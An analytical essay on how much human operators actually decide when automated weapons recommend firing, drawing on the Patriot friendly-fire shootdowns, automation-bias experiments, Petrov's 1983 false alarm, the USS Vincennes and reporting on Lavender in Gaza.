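In four seconds, the operator can glance at the thermal camera and perhaps at the transponder reply, but can hardly ask a colleague a question and hear the answer. Three tenths of a second is too short for any of these. The operator could fire later, since the gun still works at closer range, but each second of delay brings the slower missile 300 metres nearer and, at 4,500 rounds a minute, means the gun fires 75 fewer rounds.

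The console's designers could change these figures more than the operator can. If the indication appeared when the program ranked the threat, at 9,100 metres, the operator would gain about 18 seconds against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. False alarms would probably increase, because the program would have tracked each object for less time.

Many harmless objects are also slow. A helicopter flying at 50 metres a second takes 72 seconds to cover 3,600 metres, which is long enough for an operator to look at it properly and call the bridge. A friendly jet is the difficult case because it can fly as fast as the slower missile.

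### The Tornado

Two US Army Patriot missile crews made that mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first shot down the Royal Air Force Tornado mentioned earlier.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that one was coming directly towards them. The system queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no response. The crew launched a Patriot missile, which killed both airmen.

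The board listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the routes that planners had given returning aircraft. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. However, Bode and Watts point out that if the criteria are too narrow, the system will fail to recognise some real missiles.

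Several of the other factors deprived the battery's crew of evidence. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted or an unencrypted code. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

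The crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as a Phalanx operator has against a slow missile under the assumptions above. Studying the symbol for longer would not have told them much, but waiting probably would have saved the aircraft. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training discouraged waiting because it taught them to engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats instead of false alarms.

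Neither country's investigators blamed the crew. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew complied with the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, but the British board criticised those rules as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed procedures. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder, whereas the British board also found fault with how the US Army had programmed and used Patriot.

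It is less clear which mode the battery was in. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot crews make each firing decision, while in automatic mode, once someone has set the system to "ready", it can fire without further human action. Bode and Watts write that the United States used automatic mode in the 2003 war. But in the British account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests they consented to this particular shot. If so, the rules permitted them to fire in self-defence, and the computer supplied nearly all their grounds for doing so. They could have refused, but had almost no basis for refusing.

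### The F/A-18

Ten days later, on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad when they flew into an area near Karbala that a Patriot battalion was defending. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, describes what followed. An airborne radar aircraft had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but classified them as "unknown" and did not match its tracks to the friendly ones. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was protecting. The operator ordered the firing units to switch to "operate" mode, and a few seconds later the system automatically fired on the jet, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

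On this account, the last human act before the launch was a change of status. Whether that amounted to a decision to fire depends on what the people involved thought the change would do. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's investigators found that two batteries had reported an incoming missile to a command centre. The staff there believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly, and ordered the battery that appeared to be the target to launch status. So they seem to have meant the order to produce a shot, and with one apparent missile on the screen, it was much the same as an order to fire.

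Still, the order did more than a trigger pull, which is consent to only one shot. The order was consent to the first shot, and it also switched the Patriot to management by exception for any later ones. In automatic mode, a Patriot can keep firing at whatever it classifies as a threat until someone changes its status again. If the system had reported a second false missile a minute later, no one would have had to approve the second launch.

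Both batteries' reports came from Patriot systems, and two machines with the same software can make the same mistake. Even so, the reports may also have looked like independent confirmation. The published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet.

Investigators placed more blame on the people in this case. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, and NBC News reported violations of procedure. CNA adds that the operator did not examine the track information before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available data, which identified the jet as friendly. The computer's classification prevailed in both shootdowns. The Tornado's crew died partly because evidence had not reached the battery. Only the operator in the shootdown that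 killed White could have overturned the classification by checking the available data.

CNA uses the case to argue against concentrating on the final decision to fire. It lists earlier opportunities for human control, such as where commanders placed the batteries, whether planners set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and whether the battery told a higher headquarters before engaging. A safe corridor might well have saved White even if no one at the console had done better. This is a good argument about how to prevent deaths, but it does less to show who decided this shot, as with Horowitz's argument about commanders. Bode and Watts count two friendly aircraft among Patriot's eleven engagements in this war, so wrong prompts were not rare.

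### Triggers that wait for the computer

Some rifles instead have a computer time the shot. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a computerised sight that several armies have bought, largely for shooting down small drones. The soldier marks a target in the sight, and the computer tracks it. The soldier then squeezes and holds the trigger, and the rifle fires only when the computer calculates that the bullet will hit.

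Fighter planes in the First World War used a gear that worked on the same principle. It let the pilot's gun fire forwards through the propeller only when no blade was in the way. The pilot held the trigger and the gear set the instant of each shot, yet nobody would say that the gear decided to shoot at the enemy. The sight likewise calculates whether the bullet will hit the target, not whether the soldier ought to shoot it. On this view, the computer governs only the timing of the shot, after the soldier has decided everything that matters.

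This is convincing when the wait is very short. If the soldier holds the trigger for three seconds, the person in the sight may drop a weapon or a child may run into view. The soldier can withdraw consent by letting go, but people take at least about a fifth of a second to react to what they see, and a computer can release the shot faster than that. A soldier who sees the child may already be letting go when the rifle fires. In that short interval, the timing determines whether the soldier still wants the shot when it is fired.

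Withholding a shot is a different kind of power. If the computer allows a shot only when it calculates a hit, a soldier cannot fire a warning shot beside someone. Unless the soldier can switch this control off, the computer has a veto, like an interlock on Phalanx, but it cannot fire unless the soldier is pressing the trigger.

The marking step keeps the choice of target with the soldier. If the rifle instead fired at any person-shaped object that crossed the line of aim while the soldier held the trigger, a soldier who swept it across a crowd would have decided that someone should be shot, and the computer would have picked out whom. If the computer proposed the targets and the soldier only confirmed them, the system would be close to Phalanx in manual mode, except that the computer would also choose when to fire.

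With the held trigger, the soldier consents to the shot only while squeezing, so doing nothing stops it. Patriot's change of status lacks this protection. A status switch that returned the battery to standby unless an operator kept it pressed would give the launch crew the same protection.

### Changing the console

In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ioana Puscas examines the interface as one of the ways people control a weapon while using it. She does not treat good design as enough by itself, and the Tornado case supports her, since a different layout of buttons would not have loaded the missing codes.

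In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of control that are useful for judging changes to a console. These are the person's freedom to choose, ability to affect what the system does, available time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. A person who scores badly on these may have only "nominal" control, meaning they are there mainly to satisfy a policy. Most proposed remedies improve one dimension but use up time, and in the Phalanx example the person has about four seconds at best.

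One proposal is to block the shot until the operator gives a reason, such as "seen on camera" or "no friendly flight on this bearing". Some evidence suggests that a little work keeps people informed. Olson describes a simulator experiment in which a system automatically loaded air traffic instructions into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed instead, some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot. But a menu of reasons could become a formality if operators learn to tap the first item. Asking for reasons only when the operator refuses to fire would be worse than not asking at all, because it would make firing the easier choice.

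A second view improves the operator's understanding of the situation if it comes from an independent sensor. A second screen that shows the same radar track in another colour adds no information. The view also has to be easy to read. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to catch an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered. For a gun, this is a reason to put a plain camera picture next to the indication rather than a menu of sensor data.

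Requiring a second person's approval can stop more wrong shots, but also more right ones. Suppose that each of two people refuses half the wrong prompts and a tenth of the right ones, and that both must approve. If they judge independently, the share of wrong prompts that get through falls from 50% to 25%, while the share of right prompts they refuse rises from 10% to 19%. If the second person just follows the first, the requirement only adds delay.

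A second person may also be wrong. CNA describes two American pilots who spotted a convoy with something orange on its vehicles near Basra in March 2003. They thought it might be the panels that mark friendly forces, so they asked their controller, who told them that no friendly forces were near. They concluded that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. No computer had recommended the attack, and the pilots had consulted a second person, as a two-person rule requires.

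The US Army tried a strict version of outside approval after the Patriot shootdowns. According to Bode and Watts, crews now need specific authorisation from the Air Force's controlling authority before they engage. John Hawley, the army's Patriot psychologist, wrote that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. A less restrictive rule could require outside approval only for targets slow enough to be aircraft. It would still rely on the system to measure speed correctly, though, and Patriot had misidentified a jet as a ballistic missile.

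Refusing should also be easy. Under consent, the operator refuses by doing nothing, so the obstacle is what they expect to happen afterwards, which a console cannot change. Under exception, the veto has to work at once and visibly. This is hard to get right, since substantial numbers of pilots in the *Automation management strategies* survey reported that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. Olson's example of a bad override is the crash of an airliner at Nagoya. The crew had accidentally selected a mode for climbing away from the runway, and the system then blocked the correction they were trying to make.

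The Tornado case suggests adding a third option between firing and refusing. A "check again" button would hold the shot for a few seconds while the system took new measurements and reclassified the object. The operator would not have to choose between trusting the computer and overruling it, and against a slow or distant object the delay would add little risk. A missile at Mach 2 leaves no time for this or any of the other remedies. Boardman and McNeish name point defence, the job that Phalanx does, as a case in which the required speed may rule out supervision in real time. The only remaining option is to limit in advance what the gun may fire at, and where.

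## How often people follow a machine's advice to shoot

If a relay could replace the operator, people advised to shoot should do so almost every time, even when the advice is wrong. Researchers can test this by asking people to judge a target, showing them a machine's advice and letting them change their answer. People may follow wrong advice too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject sound advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion.

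### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task three years earlier. The 702 came from the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, and were those aged 25 or under who had attended university.

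Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The features were partly hidden in the five easier real rounds, and a feature could be completely hidden in the five harder ones.

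After most answers, the participant received a second opinion from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could then change the answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained, but made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer was final.

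Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, by both sets of figures in the paper. The summary tables give rates of 14% of advised rounds for cadets and 23% for the public, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

These rates understate the effect of the advice because they include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that is right at random half the time, the two differ in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant is. On the higher figures, cadets therefore switched to the advised answer in at most 28% of disagreements, and the public in at most 46%.

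To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, where a careful participant could have caught the error. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds and members of the public in 18.2%.

The difference may reflect how well each group could tell the aircraft apart rather than military training. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what they would have scored by guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick with their first answer. The adjustment includes practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it probably doesn't remove the whole effect.

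The groups differed in other ways too. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, whereas the cadets answered in May 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received a small amount of course credit. Nobody tested the cadets before their training, so the academy may simply admit people who are harder to sway. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it.

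The paper also reports that cadets were no better than the public at avoiding algorithm aversion, which it found in 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably do not measure aversion. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds, about 524, included AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant.

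Only about half of those 516 rounds came with correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations to produce a figure that large. It is much more likely that most of these cadets already had the right answer and kept it. It therefore remains unclear whether training affects algorithm aversion.

It is also unclear whether cadets are better than the public at telling good advice from bad. They switched less after every kind of advice, and a person who ignored all advice would show no automation bias without being any better at judging it. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). This is the best evidence that cadets were more discerning. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help here because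 the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone and had to decide whether to fire as well as identify the target. In each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

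Participants gave a first answer, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to launch a missile. The robot agreed with the first answer in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was correct. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

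Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing that their first answer implied | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

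After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance. Over the whole task, the loss in accuracy was about half the loss in the table, because the robot agreed in half of the trials and nearly everyone then kept their answer. If first answers were equally accurate in both halves, overall accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

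The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded similarly to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, participants changed 67.9% of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. The high rates therefore do not depend on a robot with a face. Of these designs, the text box is the closest to a naval console.

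Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's advice was less likely to persuade them to strike than to hold fire. The percentages in the table combine both kinds of change and therefore probably overstate how often the robot could persuade someone to strike. A ship's crew might be easier to persuade to fire than to hold fire, since failing to shoot at a real missile could kill them.

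### When giving way is reasonable

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, and since the robot's answers were random, participants certainly trusted it more than it deserved. Whether they reasoned badly is a separate question. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, there are two possibilities:

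- She is right and the robot is wrong, with probability 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144.
- She is wrong and the robot is right, with probability 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224.

Given her beliefs, the robot is right in about 61% of disagreements (0.224 / 0.368), so she should defer to it. More generally, if both answers are equally likely beforehand, she does best to follow whichever is more accurate, her own judgment or the robot's. The online participants thought the robot was more accurate, rating its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85.

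Twelve trials are too few for people to infer from frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they could have. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with this participant about 4.4 times in twelve, compared with six times for the random robot. Few people would notice the difference, let alone be sure what it meant.

So the experiment is better evidence that people assume a machine is competent than that they ignore what they know. The participants had only their memory of a symbol, seen for less than a second, to weigh against the robot's advice. An operator would be making a worse mistake if the console's recommendation led him to fire at a helicopter he could see on the thermal camera.

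Participants also deferred to the machine selectively. In the first experiment, those who changed their identifications had started with an average confidence of about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. They were also more likely to change an answer that was wrong. We would expect both patterns from people who were weighing the advice, even if they gave it a lot of weight, and neither from a relay that simply passed the advice on.

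The students who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it than they had been in their own, at about 48. When the robot happened to agree with a student, confidence rose by about 16 points. An operator's confidence after a shot is therefore poor evidence that he checked the target, since a machine that agrees with him at random can raise it.

### What moves people towards or away from the machine

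People deciding whether to follow a machine compare its accuracy with their own, but they have to estimate both, usually from indirect signs such as how the last few attempts went or what somebody told them about the machine's testing. This helps explain why the same person can follow a machine's wrong advice in one case, after overestimating the machine, and reject its correct advice in another, after overestimating themselves.

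In the nine-country experiment, people who had failed every practice round switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, while people with a perfect practice score switched after 18%. This is sensible, because they had learned something about their own ability from the practice rounds. Harder rounds raised the switching rate by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds had both better-hidden features and less time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hurry from that of poor evidence.

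Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by 1.7 points on average, and by more among people who already trusted AI more than most. A good test record may not matter much to someone who regards AI as sinister. People switched more readily for an untested algorithm than for an untrained human analyst, but they preferred the human when both had been well tested.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in experience with AI, which they measured by combining quiz questions about AI with people's familiarity with it and use of it. They estimated how often people at each level of experience would change their answer on an AI's advice. The estimate rose from 20% at the lowest level to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. They interpret this as beginner's overconfidence. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and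 people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve alone does not support all of this, because it counts switches to right answers together with switches to wrong ones. A 16% switching rate could be well judged or too low. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence about people who did badly in the practice rounds. The share of these people's switches on an algorithm's advice that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. That is a gain in judgement, though people with more background in AI may also differ in other ways, such as education.

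All these influences are small. The factors in Horowitz and Kahn's model, including country, explain less than 2% of the variation in who switched after AI advice, so knowing an operator's age, education and practice score would hardly help predict whether he would follow a given recommendation.

A machine's track record may matter more, but the aircraft and drone experiments could not test this because their advisers had no track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

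There is less evidence on workload. PsyPost reports a study of fighter pilots working with unreliable drones, in which pilots who trusted the drones more also reported less mental workload. Trust may reduce workload by saving pilots the effort of checking the drones, but a lighter workload may also make it easier to trust them. The researchers found no sign that a bad experience with one drone system made pilots warier of similar ones, though one of them, Lyons, cautioned that this needs to be confirmed in other settings. If it holds, a sailor who has caught one system in a mistake may be no more careful with a similar one.

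### An adviser of three months' standing

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had only just met their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with theirs through three months of command exercises. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human who provided the same support for the other 21.

Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which soldiers or civilians had to die. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and later minimising civilian deaths.

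After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). The rates were almost identical even though some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the effects of robot and human advice.

Of the 30 cadets who had moved, 28 moved again after the second recommendation, and 16 finished where they had started. The first recommendation may have influenced them only weakly, so that they returned to their own view when they got the chance, or they may have followed whichever advice came last. Tossell and colleagues gave every cadet the recommendations in the same order, so we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The experiment also had no group without advice, and some people change their answer to a hard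 question just because they are asked again.

This dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than automation bias. The advice also differed from a recommendation to fire, because a cadet can judge whether "minimise total deaths" is a good principle. An operator who sees "recommend fire" has to accept or reject a claim about an object that may be hard to see.

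### How far advice falls short of settling the choice

Neither the aircraft nor the drone experiments closely resemble a watch on a warship.

| | Aircraft experiments | Drone experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Right or wrong at random | Agreed or disagreed at random |
| Evidence independent of the adviser | Visible features, some hidden | Memory of a brief symbol |
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft | No limit on answering |
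| Stakes | None | None, though participants saw pictures of civilians and of a strike's damage |

In these experiments, cadets gave way to the machine in at most 28% of disagreements, and online drone operators in as many as 67%. A relay would have given way in all of them. Even when people believed the machine was more capable and had almost nothing to check it against, they kept their own identification about a third of the time. The advice strongly influenced their decisions but, on average, did not determine them.

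The published rates are percentages of decisions, though, so they do not show how many participants followed the robot every time. A rate of 60% could mean that everyone gave way in six disagreements out of ten, or that six people in ten always gave way and the other four never did. In the second case, the machine would govern most of the group completely.

Participants may also have been more independent than a gun crew would be because they committed to an answer before getting any advice, whereas a Phalanx operator may form no opinion until the recommend-fire indication appears. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a period of deliberation before any advice as a possible remedy for overtrust. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. If deliberating first also helps with weapons, their participants already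 had some of that benefit. Researchers could measure how much by showing half the participants the advice first.

No one measured what people do when the machine gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues point out that automation bias includes failing to act because no alert came, which their design could not detect. An operator who sees a missile on the camera but waits for an alert that never comes is following the machine as closely as one who fires whenever it recommends firing.

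## What happened in real alerts and attacks

Experimenters decide when a machine will give bad advice, so they can count how often people follow it. In real operations, investigators have to reconstruct what a screen displayed and what its users believed, usually after something has gone badly wrong. The evidence from the four cases below is uneven. The US Navy published its investigation of the USS Vincennes, but the main source for Stanislav Petrov's false alarm is Petrov himself. Much of what outsiders know about targeting software in Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous sources.

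### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. His job was to tell his superiors whether the United States had launched missiles. He had no weapon to fire, so his decision was about what to report.

Petrov described the alarm to the BBC in 2013. A siren sounded and a red, back-lit screen displayed the word "launch". The system rated the information's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Both messages are status displays in their English translation.

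Petrov had some evidence besides the alarm. Satellite radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. He was surprised that the alert had passed nearly thirty layers of checks so quickly. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and he knew the Soviet military had rushed the warning system into service. No rule limited how long he could think, but every minute he took would have left the leadership less time to respond to a real attack. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

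Petrov also told the BBC that the protocol required him to rely on the computer's readouts, and that the radar operators were only a support service. If so, he was in much the same position as the Boeing captain over Überlingen, because people in authority had told him to act on the machine's output. A relay in his place would have passed the alarm on, but Petrov did not, so the computer did not govern his report. Of the four cases, his most clearly supports the view that the operator decides.

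It is less clear how many other officers would have done the same. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, a post by a law professor and a law student, uses the episode to argue that people need a way to regain control of automated weapons. It predicts that the more accurate such systems become, the more people will hesitate to overrule them. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new and unfinished, and an officer who had seen ten years of correct alerts would have had less reason to doubt it.

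It also helped him that the satellites reported so few missiles. If they had reported several hundred, he would have lost his best argument for a false alarm, and the number would have suggested a real attack. Looking back, he put the odds at about even. An officer who thinks the odds are even should reject the alarm only if he believes that reporting a false attack is worse than failing to report a real one. That belief was reasonable because ground radars would have detected real missiles later in their flight. The "highest" rating applied to the satellite data and did not reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be.

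Petrov's report would have gone to superiors who still had to decide what to do and might have waited for the radars, so the Lieber post may overstate his role when it describes him as having narrowly averted a nuclear launch. A gun operator who refuses a recommendation has no second set of sensors or later decision to fall back on, and risks his own life if he is wrong. Petrov's refusal shows that a person can reject an emphatic alert, but he had minutes to think, other people to ask and an engineer's knowledge of how the system might fail. A Phalanx operator facing a fast missile doesn't have minutes to think or anyone to ask, and may lack that knowledge.

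### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the USS Vincennes had more time to decide than a Phalanx operator, and according to the Navy, their computer's information was correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked targets by radar, displayed them and controlled the ship's missiles. The crew mistook the airliner, an Airbus A300, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

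Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. His 1988 report compared what the crew remembered with the data that Aegis had recorded.

| | What members of the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet shortly before the launch |
| Speed | Increasing as it approached | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner |
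| Transponder code | A military code associated with F-14s | A civilian code |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. Once someone reported an F-14, the crew expected an attack and interpreted later information to fit that expectation. The military code was probably a real signal from a different aircraft. The sailor who read it seems to have left his equipment set to query the area around the airport, where a military aircraft may have replied.

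Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the fight against the gunboats during that time. The aircraft was coming towards him and did not answer repeated radio warnings, although most of these went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. He knew that Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas and that an aircraft had attacked USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier. But one officer said aloud that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. A sailor checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, perhaps because it had left late. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and shared its data with Vincennes, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

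P. W. Singer, a political scientist, gives a different account in *Wired for War* (2009). He writes that Aegis displayed the airliner with a symbol for an F-14, and the crew trusted the symbol over the hard data. The system was in semi-automatic mode, so people had to authorise the shot, but none of the eighteen sailors and officers in the command crew was willing to challenge the computer. Singer adds that the Navy allowed Vincennes to fire without asking a more senior officer because it trusted ships with Aegis more.

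The two accounts agree that a person authorised the launch, but they disagree about the source of the mistake. Fogarty's is better supported here because he had the recordings. He traced the F-14 identification to a sailor's reading of a transponder code. The "hard data" Singer contrasts with the computer also came from the computer. If the crew deferred to Aegis, they deferred to a label one of them had supplied and disregarded the altitude the system had measured.

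A weaker form of Singer's argument still holds, because a label on a screen can look more authoritative than the guess behind it. An officer may ask a sailor who says "F-14" how he knows, but assume that the system has already checked when the same label appears on a display. Singer's remark about the authority to fire suggests another kind of deference, in which a navy trusts a system enough to remove one of the human checks around it.

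Although Fogarty found that the data were right, the display had flaws, and he recommended improving the displays. The large screens represented aircraft as symbols and did not show whether they were climbing. To find out, a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen. The shared data network had also given the airliner a new track number during the approach. Some later analysts think that someone asked for the height of the old number, which by then belonged to another aircraft that was descending. If they are right, the computer gave the correct height for the number requested, but the crew had asked about the wrong aircraft.

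By the Navy's account, the crew made the decision themselves, contrary to what the machine had measured. This is a problem for the view that human approval is a safeguard, because the humans made the error. It is also a problem for the view that whether a computer governs the decision depends on conditions such as time and independent information. Rogers had about eighteen times as long as a Phalanx operator has against a slow missile under the earlier assumptions. He also had a colleague who doubted the threat, but his crew still got it wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made nearly the opposite mistake, because they accepted the computer's misclassification of the aircraft.

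### Lavender in Gaza

Petrov and Rogers each had to respond to a single event that seemed to be growing more dangerous by the minute. Officers who choose targets for an air campaign usually face no incoming missile, and any pressure to hurry comes from their commanders. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The two outlets shared the testimony with the Guardian, which also reported on it.

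In their account, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human operators set the score above which someone became a potential target. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 men. The army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets to analysts, who decided whether to pass them on.

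One officer told the reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to *+972*, officers mainly checked whether the target was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

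Checking a target's sex removes some errors. If Lavender has attached a fighter's record to a phone that a woman now uses, an officer who listens to a call may notice. But the check cannot catch a man whom the system has wrongly classed as a fighter. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would have been wrong. An officer who checked only sex would approve the men among them just as often as the men who were correctly listed, and so would score zero on those cases, like the invented Operator A.

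*+972* also reported that officers were essentially asked to treat Lavender's classification of a person as an order, and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. This would meet the rule test as well, because commanders would have made the output binding. The system would then have governed the choice of individuals. People still decided to attack suspected junior fighters, where to set the cutoff score and how many civilian deaths to accept. An officer who defended the practice said that in wartime there is no time to go through the whole process with every low-ranking target, so one accepts the software's margin of error. Accepting that margin is a human decision that covers thousands of cases at once, made without examining any of them.

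The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. If analysts did this, the output served as a status display and the analysts made the decision.

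Both sides acknowledge that a database existed but disagree about what it produced and how much checking followed. The directive requiring independent checks is evidence only of what officers were supposed to do. It and the six officers' accounts of what some of them did could both be accurate if commanders under pressure for more targets tolerated shortcuts. The Guardian's sources described such pressure and said that in earlier wars officers had discussed each identification and a legal adviser had signed off on it.

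Later reporting has established more about Israel's automated tools than about the 20 seconds officers were said to spend on each name from Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2026) states that it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. In 2026 Haaretz described internal military documents about Server in the Sky, software on Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets in real time and determines whether to relay the information to command centres, air crews or ground forces. The documents are strong evidence that automated classification plays a large part in Israeli targeting. But they concern a different system from Lavender, and the testimony remains the main public evidence of how long officers spent on each name.

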